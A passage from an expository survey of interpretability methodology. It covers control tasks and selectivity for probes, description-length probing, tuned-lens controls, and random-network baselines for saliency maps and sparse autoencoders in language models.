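RECAP covers only facts chosen in advance, and it has to continue for as long as the model is training. When the researchers trained Pythia further without the classifiers, most of the benefit was gone within 250 steps. The method also guarantees only that an activation contains a fact. Changing the activations at that layer barely changed the model's behavior, so the model may store these facts where a probe can find them without using them.

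## How much of a probe's accuracy comes from the probe?

RECAP, like many other studies, uses probes to check whether an activation contains a fact. But a probe can also score well by doing part of the task itself. According to Barez and colleagues, researchers between 2016 and 2019 used probes to find many kinds of information in network activations, from parts of speech to sentence length. Researchers also asked how much of these results came from the probes, which led to the first widely used control for a learned readout.

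### Linear and multilayer probes

A linear probe gives each possible label a score, which is a weighted sum of the activation's entries plus a constant:

linear probe = softmax(A h + b).

A multilayer probe first computes a set of intermediate values, called hidden units, and sets the negative ones to zero:

multilayer probe = softmax(W₂ ReLU(W₁ h)).

The extra step makes a large difference. As the earlier example of Mars and Earth showed, a weighted sum can't give the right color in every case if some prompts ask about the other planet. Let x be +1 for Mars and −1 for Earth, and let y be −1 for those prompts and +1 for the rest. The answer is "red" when x and y are equal, which two hidden units can detect:

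ReLU(x + y − 1) + ReLU(−x − y − 1)

is 1 when x and y are equal and 0 otherwise. A multilayer probe could therefore report the color with perfect accuracy even if the model had never combined the planet with the question.

A flexible probe can also memorize the label that goes with each word, if the activation identifies the word the model has just read. This can give high accuracy in part-of-speech tagging, because most words nearly always have the same part of speech.

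Some researchers prefer linear probes, which can find only information that is easy to access. Others point out that a network may encode a property nonlinearly, which a linear probe would miss. Accuracy alone doesn't resolve this disagreement, because it doesn't separate the probe's contribution from the activation's.

### Random labels for words

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed measuring how well a probe can memorize. Their main task was part-of-speech tagging with 45 tags. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag. If "cat" was given the tag for past-tense verbs, it kept that tag in every sentence, in both the training and the test data. They drew the tags in proportion to their real frequencies, so that guessing common tags would work about equally well in both tasks.

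The random tags have nothing to do with language, so the network can't have learned them. To get them right, a probe has to recognize each word and remember its tag. The highest possible accuracy is therefore roughly the share of test words that also appear in the training data. Selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

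Hewitt and Liang tested probes on the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018 whose activations have 1,024 entries. The table shows four of their probes. The "narrow" linear probe reduces each activation to ten numbers before making a prediction.

| Probe | Approximate number of weights | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 46,000 | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
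| Linear, narrow | 11,000 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| Multilayer, 1,000 hidden units | 1,070,000 | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Multilayer, 10 hidden units | 11,000 | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The first and third probes are 0.1 percentage points apart on the real task, but the multilayer probe is 21.6 points better on the control task. Its small advantage in tagging could easily come from its greater capacity to memorize. The number of weights is a poor guide to this capacity, since the two smallest probes have about the same number but the multilayer one memorizes far more.

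Hewitt and Liang also found that dropout, the most common way to limit a probe, did little for selectivity in tagging. Dropout switches off random units during training to prevent overfitting, but a memorized table of words isn't overfitted in the usual sense, since it works just as well on new sentences. Using fewer hidden units, fewer training sentences or a penalty on large weights raised selectivity, but only for some settings.

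Low selectivity shows that the probe could have achieved much of its accuracy by memorizing tags, so it is a rough guide to how likely a good score would be without the structure. A selectivity of 4.5 doesn't mean that the activation supplied 4.5 points of the accuracy and the probe the other 92.8, because a probe that can memorize tags may not need to when the activation already makes them easy to read.

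Measuring selectivity can change how researchers compare layers. A linear probe is slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), which had led several studies to conclude that the first layer represents parts of speech better. But selectivity is higher on the second layer (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify in the first layer because it is closer to the input, and that probes there use word identity as a shortcut.

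### A selective probe can still do the work

Besides memorizing words, a probe can do arithmetic. Suppose again that an activation holds 17 and 25 in two coordinates, but not their sum. A linear probe with a weight of 1 on each coordinate will return 42, and it will be right for every other pair too. A control task could assign each pair of numbers a fixed random answer. A probe with two weights and a constant can't reproduce hundreds of random answers, so its selectivity will be almost as high as possible, even though the probe itself computed the sum.

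Control tasks detect probes that can store many arbitrary associations, but not probes that apply a simple rule. High selectivity is therefore not evidence that the network has already applied the rule.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, raise a different objection to the control task. They point out that its ideal solution has no trained weights and simply looks up the tag a word had in the training data, guessing the most common tag for new words. Choosing probes by selectivity therefore means choosing probes that are bad at memorizing. They see no reason to penalize memorization, since people also have to memorize words to know a language.

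The two groups even interpret the same errors differently. Hewitt and Liang's multilayer probe often labeled singular names that end in "s", such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co.", as plural. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the probe combined one cue for names with another for plurals, which the network may never have done. Pimentel and colleagues reply that more complex probes make fewer errors overall, so researchers who want to avoid misreading an activation should use the best probe available. This is good advice for estimating how much can be predicted from an activation, but it doesn't help determine whether the network or the probe combined the cues.

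### The information was in the sentence all along

Pimentel and colleagues' main argument concerns what probing can establish in principle. A network computes its activations from a sentence, so they can't contain information about the sentence's grammar that the sentence lacks. If no two sentences produce the same activations, nothing is lost either, because one could in theory work back from the activations to the sentence. Writing T for the labels, S for the sentence and R for all its activations together, the mutual information is therefore the same:

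I(T; R) = I(T; S).

The result holds for any network that keeps its inputs distinct, regardless of what it has learned. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that there is "no difference", in terms of information, between a probe learning a task and an activation encoding it. They also conclude that bigger probes are better, because a probe's average error in bits is never less than the true remaining uncertainty, and a better probe comes closer to it.

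To put a probe's score in context, they change the activation and keep the labels. Their control function replaces each activation with a fixed vector for the word, which removes the influence of the surrounding sentence. The gain is

gain = uncertainty about the label given the word − uncertainty given the activation.

In English, the uncertainty about a word's part of speech is 3.61 bits before anything is known about the word. A standard word vector (fastText) reduces it to 0.39 bits, and an activation from the language model BERT reduces it to 0.23. The difference of 0.16 bits is 4.4% of the original uncertainty. BERT did better than the word vectors in only five of eleven languages. Its advantage was larger for grammatical relations between words, which depend more on context, but never exceeded about 12%.

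In six languages, the measured gain for parts of speech was slightly negative, although the true gain cannot be. The probes had too little training data to learn everything available in BERT's activations. The experiment therefore shows a gap between the theorem and what probes achieve in practice. An encrypted sentence also contains all the information in the original, but its grammar is hard to find. Activations differ in how easily a probe can extract the label from them, and Pimentel and colleagues end by calling for a better definition of this ease of extraction.

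*An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) concludes that randomizing the labels and randomizing the activations are equivalent ways to choose a probe, and that either is better than relying on the probe's error alone. The fastText vectors aren't random, however, so using them as a control measures more specifically how much the context adds to the word.

### Prompting as a probe

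Using a control task also means assuming that accuracy on random labels measures only the probe. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, found a case that seems to contradict this. They trained a prefix, a set of up to 200 artificial token vectors placed before the input, so that GPT-2 itself would produce the label as its next token, without a classifier on top. The table compares this method with two ordinary probes.

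| Method | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.28% | 74.48% | 19.80 |
| Multilayer probe | 94.01% | 69.58% | 24.43 |
| Linear probe | 89.56% | 48.75% | 40.81 |

Prompting has the worst selectivity of the three methods. But Li, Cotterell and Sachan had judged it the least able to learn a task by itself, because on a GPT-2 with random weights it barely beat always guessing the most common tag, while the other two did much better. Control-task accuracy also fell sharply for all three methods on that random network. Li et al. conclude that control-task accuracy depends on the activations as well as on the probe. This must be right, since a probe can't memorize a tag for each word unless the words have distinguishable activations.

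The case against selectivity is weaker than it looks, because a prefix influences every layer of GPT-2 and can use whatever the trained network is able to do. Li, Cotterell and Sachan themselves mention this as a possible explanation for their results. Prompting looks powerless when the weights are random because the network then has little for the prefix to use. With trained weights, the prefix and the network together learned random tags for about three quarters of the words, so the control task may have correctly measured how much the combination can learn.

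### Charging the probe for its size

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, offer a definition of ease. Imagine that Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. She can train a probe and send only what it leaves uncertain. For a label to which the probe gives a probability of ½, that costs 1 bit, and for a probability of 0.99 it costs about 0.015 bits. But Bob doesn't have the probe, so she has to pay for that as well:

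description length = bits for the probe + bits for the labels given the probe.

The total message is short when a simple probe can read the labels from the activations, but a probe that has to memorize a table takes many bits to send.

Voita and Titov compute the description length in two ways. The variational code directly counts the bits needed to send the probe's weights, and weights that needn't be precise take fewer bits. With the online code, Alice never sends the probe. She sends the first 0.1% of the labels uncompressed, and she and Bob each train the same probe on them. She uses that probe to compress the next block of labels, then they both retrain on everything sent so far, and they repeat this until all the labels are sent. A probe that needs many examples to learn compresses the early blocks poorly, which increases the total number of bits.

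A later study repeated Hewitt and Liang's tagging experiment with a probe that had two hidden layers. Encoding the labels without any learning would take about 5,100 kilobits. Layer 0 contains ELMo's vectors for single words, before any context is added.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy: real task | Accuracy: control task | Variational code: real task | Variational code: control task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
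| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 163 kilobits | 267 kilobits |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 85 kilobits | 470 kilobits |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 103 kilobits | 612 kilobits |

At layer 0, the probe is more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones. This makes sense because the random tags depend only on the word, while real parts of speech sometimes depend on the sentence. But the random tags take about 60% more bits to encode. The variational code also removes hidden units that take more bits to describe than they save. At layer 0, it kept 33 and 49 inputs to the last two layers of the probe for real tags, compared with 214 and 137 for random ones.

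Description length was also more stable than accuracy. At layer 0, accuracy was higher on the random tags than on the real ones for eight of ten probe sizes, but description length was shorter on the real tags for all ten. Whether layer 1 or layer 2 had higher accuracy depended on the random seed, but their description lengths clearly differed.

Layer 1 does better than layer 2 when measured by description length, although layer 2 had higher selectivity. The random tags also take fewer bits to encode at layer 1 (470 kilobits, against 612 at layer 2), so this result doesn't refute Hewitt and Liang's explanation. Layer 1 may make real tags easier to learn partly because it makes words easier to identify.

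Voita and Titov therefore give a usable measure of how easily a probe can learn a label from an activation. But when the rule for computing the label is simple, the probe can still be the one applying it, rather than the network. Adding two numbers takes only two weights, so an activation that holds 17 and 25 but not their sum still gives a very short code for the sum.

### Six false positives in a study of steering

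Researchers now often adapt the control task to the shortcut they are worried about. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, studied function vectors, which are directions extracted from examples of a task, such as naming a country's capital. Adding a function vector to the residual stream makes a model perform the task. Across twelve tasks and six models, Nadaf found ten cases in which the function vector worked but the logit lens couldn't find the answer at any layer. The answer might have been there in a form the logit lens can't read, so Nadaf looked for it with multilayer probes that had 1,024 hidden units. A probe counted as correct if the answer was among its ten most likely tokens.

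Hewitt and Liang tested their probes on new sentences made mostly of familiar words, but Nadaf tested only on inputs that never appeared in training, so memorizing inputs couldn't help. Nadaf trained the control probes on the same activations but randomly reassigned the answers among each task's inputs, so these probes could succeed only by learning which answers are common.

On the task of naming an object's color, the probe's ten guesses included the right color for 82% to 88% of test items across the six models, but the control probes scored 88% to 99%. The task has only about eight colors, so a probe can list every common one in ten guesses without using the activation. Nadaf had required a selectivity of at least 0.05 and so rejected all six results.

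The probe passed in five of the ten cases. The clearest pass was on a version of Gemma 2 asked for a word's first letter, where the probe scored 91% and its control 35%. The weakest was on a version of Mistral asked for countries' capitals, where the probe scored 12% and its control 1%. Each task has fewer than 100 items, with a fifth of them for testing, so the Mistral difference amounts to about two countries, and a threshold of 0.05 amounts to less than one test item. Nadaf also reports each probe at its best layer out of 16 or 21 and takes the control's score from that same layer, which gives the real probe an advantage.

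For the other five cases, Nadaf concludes that none of the decoders tried could find the answer. This conclusion needs caution because, on Gemma 2, the probes scored 0% for past tenses, plurals and Spanish translations, although the logit lens found many of these answers. The probes probably failed because nearly every input in these tasks has its own answer, and a probe can hardly predict a word that was never a label in its training data. The synonym task, one of the five cases, may have the same problem. Testing on new inputs prevents memorization, but it can also make a probe miss information that is there.

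### Controlling for position in a chain of thought

Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, had to rule out a different shortcut. A chain of thought is the series of steps a model writes before its answer. They took the activation at each token of a chain and inserted it into the same model as it answered the same question directly. They labeled the activation "recovering" if the model then gave the right answer and "failed" if it didn't. They then trained linear probes to predict this label.

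Across 25 tasks, the average AUROC was 0.84 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.80 for Qwen 2.5 7B, where 0.5 is chance. However, activations from early in a chain recover the answer more often than later ones, so a probe could do well just by detecting an activation's position in the chain.

Random labels for words wouldn't test this, so Mehrafarin and Konstas assigned control labels by position. In the origin control, every activation at a given position got the same random label, so a probe could predict the label only from the position. In the within-position control, they shuffled the real labels among activations at the same position, so each position kept its true success rate but the labels no longer depended on anything else.

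| Model | Real labels | Origin control | Within-position control | Selectivity, within-position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 0.836 | 0.615 | 0.552 | 0.284 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.796 | 0.599 | 0.532 | 0.263 |

The origin control shows that the activations reveal position to some extent, but the within-position control shows that position explains only a small part of the probes' success. Selectivity against the within-position control was positive for every task in both models.

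The shuffling also removed differences between questions. If some questions are easy, activations from their chains may recover the answer at most positions. A probe could then succeed by recognizing an easy question, without detecting anything about a particular step. Shuffling the labels within each chain would measure this effect, because it would keep each question's success rate but remove the differences between its steps.

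### When the labels are the model's own answers

The labels in this experiment describe what the model does, not a fact about language or the world. The same is true when a probe predicts which option a model will choose or whether it will answer correctly. As with a tuned lens, the labels include the model's mistakes, so the probe can't score well just by computing the right answers. But the probe can still predict behavior from the prompt, as an outside observer would.

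Suppose a model answers 90% of geography questions and 30% of arithmetic questions correctly, and a test has equal numbers of both. Always predicting a correct answer would be right 60% of the time. A probe that detects only the topic can predict success for geography and failure for arithmetic, and it will be right 80% of the time. With shuffled labels, a probe would score about 60% on new questions, so the selectivity would be 20 points. The control task would correctly indicate that the probe had found something real, but the probe would have found only the question's topic, which anyone can see in the prompt, and not a sign that the model knows whether it is right.

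The appropriate comparison is a second predictor that receives only the prompt and learns from the same labels on the same training questions. This is Pimentel and colleagues' control function with a different replacement for the activation:

gain = accuracy from the activation − accuracy from the text.

If the text predictor scores 80% and the probe 82%, the probe adds two percentage points. The text-only baseline in the previous section served the same purpose for question-answering verbalizers, and it did as well as the best of them.

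The gain is more informative when the text predictor is stronger. A list of keywords is too easy to beat, so a language model of similar size, trained on the same labels, is a much fairer comparison. In principle, a perfect text predictor would always match the probe, because the prompt determines the activation. But it could do so by simulating the whole model, and it would then be reproducing the model's internal computation rather than predicting the behavior from outside. A positive gain therefore means that, for a predictor of that strength, the behavior is easier to predict from the activation than from the text.

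Questions on which the model behaves unexpectedly are the most informative. If a text predictor predicts "Canberra" as the capital of Australia but the model is about to answer "Sydney", a probe that predicts "Sydney" has picked up something specific to this model. The probe may still be reading an early sign of the mistake rather than the answer itself.

For chains of thought, the text predictor would receive the question and the chain up to the probed token. Neither of Mehrafarin and Konstas's controls does this, so their selectivity doesn't show how much information the activations provide beyond the written steps.

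### What would a control task for a tuned lens look like?

A tuned lens is a linear probe whose labels are the model's own output distributions. Belrose and colleagues cite Hewitt and Liang to explain their choice of labels, but that choice doesn't show how much of the lens's accuracy could come from its translator (the map it learns). Several controls could measure this.

The simplest baseline is the bias-only lens described earlier, which would show how much of the agreement depends on the activation. A second baseline keeps the activation unchanged and adds a trained constant. Belrose and colleagues define this "debiased" logit lens as a step toward the tuned lens. Comparing the two would show what the tuned lens's matrix adds.

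Neither version tests for learned associations like the one between Mars and red. The closest equivalent to Hewitt and Liang's control would assign each word a fixed random "next word" and train a translator to produce it. If the translator could learn thousands of these pairs, it could also store thousands of real facts that later layers look up. But the translator may be able to store far fewer, because its output has to pass through the model's own unembedding.

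One could also train the same translator, on the same activations, to match another model's outputs. A close match would show that the activations and the translator are enough to predict a computation that the original model never performs. Two good language models agree on most text, so the comparison should use prompts on which they differ. For example, the second model could be a copy of the first, edited to give Mars's color as "green". If the translator learns "green" from the original model's layer six as easily as it learned "red", its agreement is no evidence that the layer contains either color. The layer could still contain "red", because a translator could learn to turn a stored "red" into "green".

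No published study appears to have run such a control on a tuned lens. The nearest is in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, which trained one lens on the model's outputs and another on the correct odds of the random sequences. Both lenses came closest to the correct odds at early and middle layers. The pattern is therefore less likely to depend on one choice of target, but the two targets are very similar, since the model's outputs approximate the correct odds. A control needs a target that the model would not be expected to compute.

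Researchers usually report a test for overfitting instead. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) trained tuned lenses on about 226 million tokens and compared the loss on training text with the loss on held-out text. A lens that learned which planet is red during its own training, rather than decoding it from the model's activations, will also pass this test.

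Nadaf instead limited the translator's capacity by allowing it only to rescale and shift each entry of the activation. This takes about 8,000 parameters for Llama 3.1 8B, compared with almost 17 million for a full matrix. The restricted lens found the answer in only one of 14 cases in which steering worked and the logit lens failed. This seems to be a weaker negative result than the failure of a full tuned lens would be, because a weaker decoder is more likely to miss information that is present, although Nadaf considers it stronger. The restriction would have made a success more convincing, because such a small translator has little room to store facts of its own.

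## What do these methods report when the model is untrained?

A random-model baseline applies the same method and labels to an untrained network with random weights. If the method gives the same result as it does on the trained network, that result is not evidence of anything the network learned in training. This baseline differs from a control task, which uses the trained network but trains the probe on random labels.

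### Saliency maps and edge detectors

The test became well known through work on image classifiers. A saliency map is meant to highlight the pixels that mattered most to a classifier's decision, and researchers often judged these maps by eye. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the trained networks' weights with random ones, one layer at a time from the output to the input, and checked whether the maps changed.

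The plain gradient map, which shows how much the classifier's score responds to each pixel, became very different when the network's layers were randomized. Guided backpropagation computes the same gradient but discards negative values on the way back through the network. It gave almost the same map even when every layer was random. Its maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, an image-processing tool that uses no model.

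A third group of methods multiplies the gradient by the pixel's own value. In a picture of a handwritten digit, the background pixels are zero, so the product is zero there whatever the weights are. The map therefore outlines the digit even when the network is random, and a viewer could easily conclude that the network had recognized it. Adebayo and colleagues found that the signs in these maps became scrambled almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, although the maps still looked similar to the eye. So whether a method passes can depend on how one measures similarity.

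The second test used networks trained on randomly shuffled labels until they had memorized more than 95% of the training set. Shuffling the labels keeps the effects of training on the weights and removes only the relationship between images and labels. Guided backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of the digits.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) later showed that the results depend on the images. If a picture contains one object on an empty background, a correct map of a trained network and a meaningless map of a random one will both highlight that object. The researchers therefore used pictures with two objects and trained each network to classify only one of them. With these pictures, guided backpropagation highlighted the relevant object, and its maps for trained and random networks clearly differed. So when a method gives similar results for both networks,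 the test images may have prevented a difference from showing.

### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied this kind of test to SAEs in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained TopK SAEs on the residual stream of five versions of each of several Pythia language models, which had 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The embeddings in the table are the vectors that a model looks up for each token.

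| Version | Layers | Embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Step 0 | As they were before training | As they were before training |
| Re-randomized | Random, with the mean and variance of each trained matrix | Random, with the trained mean and variance |
| Re-randomized, embeddings kept | Random, with the mean and variance of each trained matrix | Trained |
| Noise control | Trained | A new random vector every time a token appears |

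In the noise control, a word such as "dog" gets a different vector each time it appears, so the activations no longer carry consistent information about the text. This control tests whether the scores can be low, because explanations of latents should fail here.

Heap and colleagues computed auto-interpretability scores for 100 latents from each SAE. Llama 3.1 70B wrote an explanation of each latent, then used it to judge whether the latent was active on the tokens marked in a passage. The score was the AUROC of these judgments.

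On Pythia-6.9B, the results for the trained model and all three random versions overlapped, while the noise control was close to chance. Explained variance for the random versions was also generally closer to the trained model's than to the noise control's. Loss recovered couldn't be compared, because a random model predicts text very badly with or without an SAE. Heap and colleagues got similar results on the two models where they trained the SAEs on ten times as much text. But the similarity was weaker in small models such as Pythia-70M, where the random versions had relatively low auto-interpretability scores.

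A side experiment on Pythia-1B shows how little the auto-interpretability score can depend on SAE quality. Heap and colleagues trained a tiny SAE with two latents per dimension instead of 64, and four active at a time instead of 32. It explained clearly less variance, but its scores were about the same.

### Single words and broader concepts

Random models may do so well because some of their latents are active on a particular word or fragment, and anyone who notices it can easily predict where the latent will be active. In the step-0 version of Pythia-6.9B, one latent at layer 12 was active on the word "trainers", whether the text was about tennis coaches, medical training devices or running shoes. In a re-randomized version, a latent at layer 28 was active on the letters "lat" in "latimes", "superlativeness" and "Dovlatov". In the trained model, by contrast, a latent at layer 8 was active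 on words like "Development" and "Authority" in passages about economic development.

Heap and colleagues measured this difference with entropy. Let pᵢ be the share of a latent's activity that falls on token i in the passages where the latent is most active. Then

entropy = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ.

A latent that is active only on "trainers" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that divides its activity equally among eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits.

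In trained models, the average entropy rose from early layers to late ones, so latents became less tied to single tokens. In random models, it tended to stay low. It was also high in the noise control, where latents were active on many kinds of tokens for no discernible reason, so high entropy doesn't by itself indicate an abstract concept. Unlike the random models and the noise control, the trained model had some latents with both high entropy and a high auto-interpretability score. These latents were active on many different tokens, and a short explanation still predicted where they were active. The average scores did not show this difference, and Heap and colleagues do not claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained models than in random ones.

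### Where trained models clearly win

Karvonen and colleagues made a similar comparison on Pythia-1B using several SAEBench scores. They trained one set of SAEs on layer 10 of the trained model and another on the same layer of the untrained model (step 0).

| Score | Result |
|---|---|
| Sparse probing | Trained model much better |
| Spurious correlation removal | Trained model much better |
| Auto-interpretability | Trained model slightly better |
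| Targeted probe perturbation | Random model better |

The last score measures whether deleting the latents for one class, such as accountants, lowers the accuracy of the probe for that class more than the accuracy of the probes for other classes. Karvonen and colleagues warn against concluding much from the random model's better score, because the score measures changes in accuracy within one model, and probes on the random model start from a much lower accuracy. They designed SAEBench to compare SAEs trained on the same model, and a random-model baseline is informative only if the score means the same thing for both models.

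Their most useful figures come from probes trained directly on the residual stream, without SAEs. These probes were 94% accurate on the trained model and 84% accurate on the random one. Guessing would be about 50% accurate, so the probes beat guessing by about 44 percentage points on the trained model and 34 on the random one.

Probes can succeed on an untrained model when individual words indicate the answer. This is often true of the tasks used, which included identifying a document's language, a product's category and a news article's topic. Each probe received the average of the activations over a whole text. Even if every word has an arbitrary vector, that average depends on which words the text contains, and a linear probe can learn which words indicate sports. The 10-point gap between the trained and untrained models is therefore a better measure of what training contributed than the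 trained model's score alone.

The difference was also clear in a one-layer transformer. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) made a random version of their model by shuffling the entries within each weight matrix. Many SAE latents in the shuffled model were active on a single token, such as "span" or "file". Others were active on apparently arbitrary parts of computer code or mathematical text, and the researchers couldn't find a sensible interpretation for them. They concluded that training had created richer structure than the token distribution alone would produce.

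They also gave an argument that doesn't need a random model. An SAE is trained only on activations, not on how the rest of the network uses them. Yet in the trained model, a latent that was active on DNA sequences also raised the scores of tokens such as "AGT" and "GCC". Regularities in the text could explain why the latent was active on DNA, but not its effect on the model's predictions, which depends on the model's weights.

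Heap and colleagues also cite earlier work on chess-playing models, where SAEs found much more meaningful structure in trained models than in random ones. They suggest that language is unusual because a rare word like "serendipitous" often corresponds to a rare concept. In chess, a concept such as a knight fork, in which one knight attacks two pieces at once, depends on the positions of several pieces. It can't be identified from a single move in a written game, so an SAE would find little sign of it in a random network that only preserves the identity of each move.

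This explanation fits most of the results. A random network scores well when individual tokens are enough, and badly when a good score requires combining them in ways that must be learned. Auto-interpretability doesn't require such combinations, since "the word trainers" is a good explanation of a latent. Testing whether "trainers" means people or shoes should separate trained from random networks much better, just as pictures with two objects did for saliency maps.

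The gap between trained and random models shrinks as models grow, and the size of the SAEs may be part of the reason. With 64 latents per dimension, an SAE has about 33,000 latents on Pythia-70M and 262,000 on Pythia-6.9B. The models' vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so only the larger SAE has enough latents for each token to have its own. Heap and colleagues similarly suspect that latents become more specific as SAEs grow.

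### What a random network passes on

The latent for "trainers" is an accurate readout because the random network's activation contains information about that word. But the latent's high score isn't evidence that the network has learned a concept.

Heap and colleagues offer two hypotheses about where the sparse structure in random networks comes from. One is that the input already has it and random layers preserve it. Write the sparse sum from the superposition hypothesis as x = Dz, where x is now a token's vector, the columns of D are the feature directions and z holds the coefficients. Multiplying by a random weight matrix W gives

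Wx = (WD)z.

Multiplying by W changes the directions to the columns of WD but leaves z unchanged, so the same few features are active. An SAE can look for the new directions as it would have for the old ones. This argument is exact only for matrix multiplication, and a real layer also contains nonlinear steps.

The other hypothesis is that random networks make their input sparser, or even create sparsity that wasn't there. To explore this, Heap and colleagues built artificial data from 512 features in 256 dimensions, with about five active at a time, and compared it with Gaussian noise that had the same mean and standard deviation. An SAE could reconstruct the structured data much more sparsely than the noise. After both passed through a small random network with one hidden layer, the structured data had only a slight advantage, which suggests that the random network produces fairly sparse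 outputs whatever it receives. When they repeated the experiment with GloVe, an older set of learned word vectors, both the word vectors and the matching noise became easier to reconstruct sparsely.

They leave open which hypothesis explains the results for transformers. The small networks had no residual stream, and in a transformer the residual stream favors preservation. Created sparsity could help explain good reconstruction scores, but it can't by itself account for high auto-interpretability scores. An explanation works only if the latent is active on recognizable text, which requires activations that still carry consistent information about the words. In the noise control, the activations didn't carry that information, and the explanations failed.

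### The dead salmon

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found voxels in the salmon whose signal appeared to be related to the task. The researchers had deliberately not corrected for the number of tests. If each of 10,000 voxels of pure noise has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false positive, about ten will look active.

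*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that interpretability has its own version of this problem, with random networks in the role of the salmon. The paper lists plausible explanations of random networks from saliency maps, probes, SAEs and even causal methods. Correcting for the number of tests isn't enough here, because a probe on a random network can beat chance for a perfectly good reason, namely that the words are still in the activations. The paper therefore replaces chance with random networks as the standard of comparison. A researcher applies the same method to B random networks and computes

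p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well as the trained one) / (B + 1).

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible value is 1/21, or about 0.048. With 100, it is about 0.01.

The researchers tried this with linear probes on three tasks, using 100 random networks for each.

| Task | Model | Compared with guessing | Compared with random networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | BERT | All layers much better | No layer significantly better |
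| Part of speech | BERT | All layers better | Only the middle layers significantly better |
| Coordinates of places | Pythia-160M | All layers much better | Final layers significantly better |

BERT may still have learned something about sentiment despite this result. The probes were trained on only 1,000 sentences, and the trained model's advantage over the random ones grew in later layers, so a larger sample might have made it significant. The paper gives a similar warning about parts of speech. The early and late layers do contain that information, but much of it is already in the token embeddings and remains after passing through random layers, so the relevant measure is how much the trained model adds.

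For the coordinates, the researchers kept Pythia's trained embeddings and randomized only the layers above them. A probe on the embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance in latitude and longitude, and this fell to about 38% after the last random layer. The trained model's final layers explained modestly more variance than the random ones. This gain amounted to about 25 standard deviations because the random networks all had very similar scores. Both the size of the gain and its significance are worth reporting.

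The paper's broader proposal is to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers would specify which questions about the network the explanation should answer, what kinds of explanation they allow, and how they measure a wrong answer. The error of an explanation is then

average over questions of distance(network's answer, explanation's answer).

For a circuit diagram, the questions might be what the network outputs when certain parts are switched off. The candidate explanations would be all possible circuits, and the distance could be the KL divergence. Researchers can ask only a limited number of questions on a limited number of inputs, so the explanation they choose is an estimate, and they should report its uncertainty. They should also test it against explicit alternatives, such as random networks. If several explanations fit equally well, they should report all of them.

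One objection is that these problems belong to particular methods and that better methods will solve them. The paper argues in response that many of the solutions so far, including probes with limited capacity and random baselines, are themselves statistical remedies that researchers introduced one at a time. It exempts exploratory work, which is meant to suggest hypotheses rather than test them.

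The paper describes these practices as needing few resources, which is true for probes. But the formula requires a researcher to apply the whole method to each random network, which for SAEs could mean training 20 more to test a single result. The framework also doesn't specify which alternatives to test, and the result can depend heavily on that choice.

### Which comparison is the right one?

A comparison of this kind is called a null. Each null removes something different, so beating it supports a different claim.

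| Null | What it removes | What a clear win suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh initialization | Everything that training changed | Training made a difference |
| Re-randomized at the trained scale | Everything learned except the typical size of the weights | The arrangement of the weights matters |
| Re-randomized, embeddings kept | What the layers learned | The layers add something to the embeddings |
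| Matched random latents | The particular choice of latent | This latent matters more than comparable ones |

A freshly initialized (step-0) model is the simplest null, but training also changes the scale of the weights. Heap and colleagues found that re-randomized models, which keep the trained scale, resembled the trained model more closely than step-0 models did, especially in the total activity of the latents in larger models. A trained model could therefore score better than a step-0 model partly because of weight scale. Karvonen and colleagues used only step-0 models, so scale may have contributed to the trained model's advantage. Bricken and colleagues shuffled the entries of each weight matrix, which preserves the exact set of values as well as their mean and variance.

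Whether the null should keep the trained embeddings depends on the claim. In the geography experiment, for example, Pythia's embeddings already contain a lot of information about where places are. Someone who claims that the later layers compute a city's location should keep the embeddings, because otherwise the comparison will attribute to the later layers information that was already in the embeddings. Someone who claims only that Pythia learned geography should randomize the embeddings too, because the model learned them from text and a null that keeps them would hide part of what it learned.

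The same reasoning applies to individual layers. To test whether layer six computes something, a researcher could keep layers one to five and re-randomize only layer six. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists this as a possible null, along with partly trained models and random rotations of the activations. Keeping the earlier layers applies Rubinov's remedy for studies of brain networks to a language model. Korznikov and colleagues' frozen baselines instead randomize part of the SAE and leave the network unchanged.

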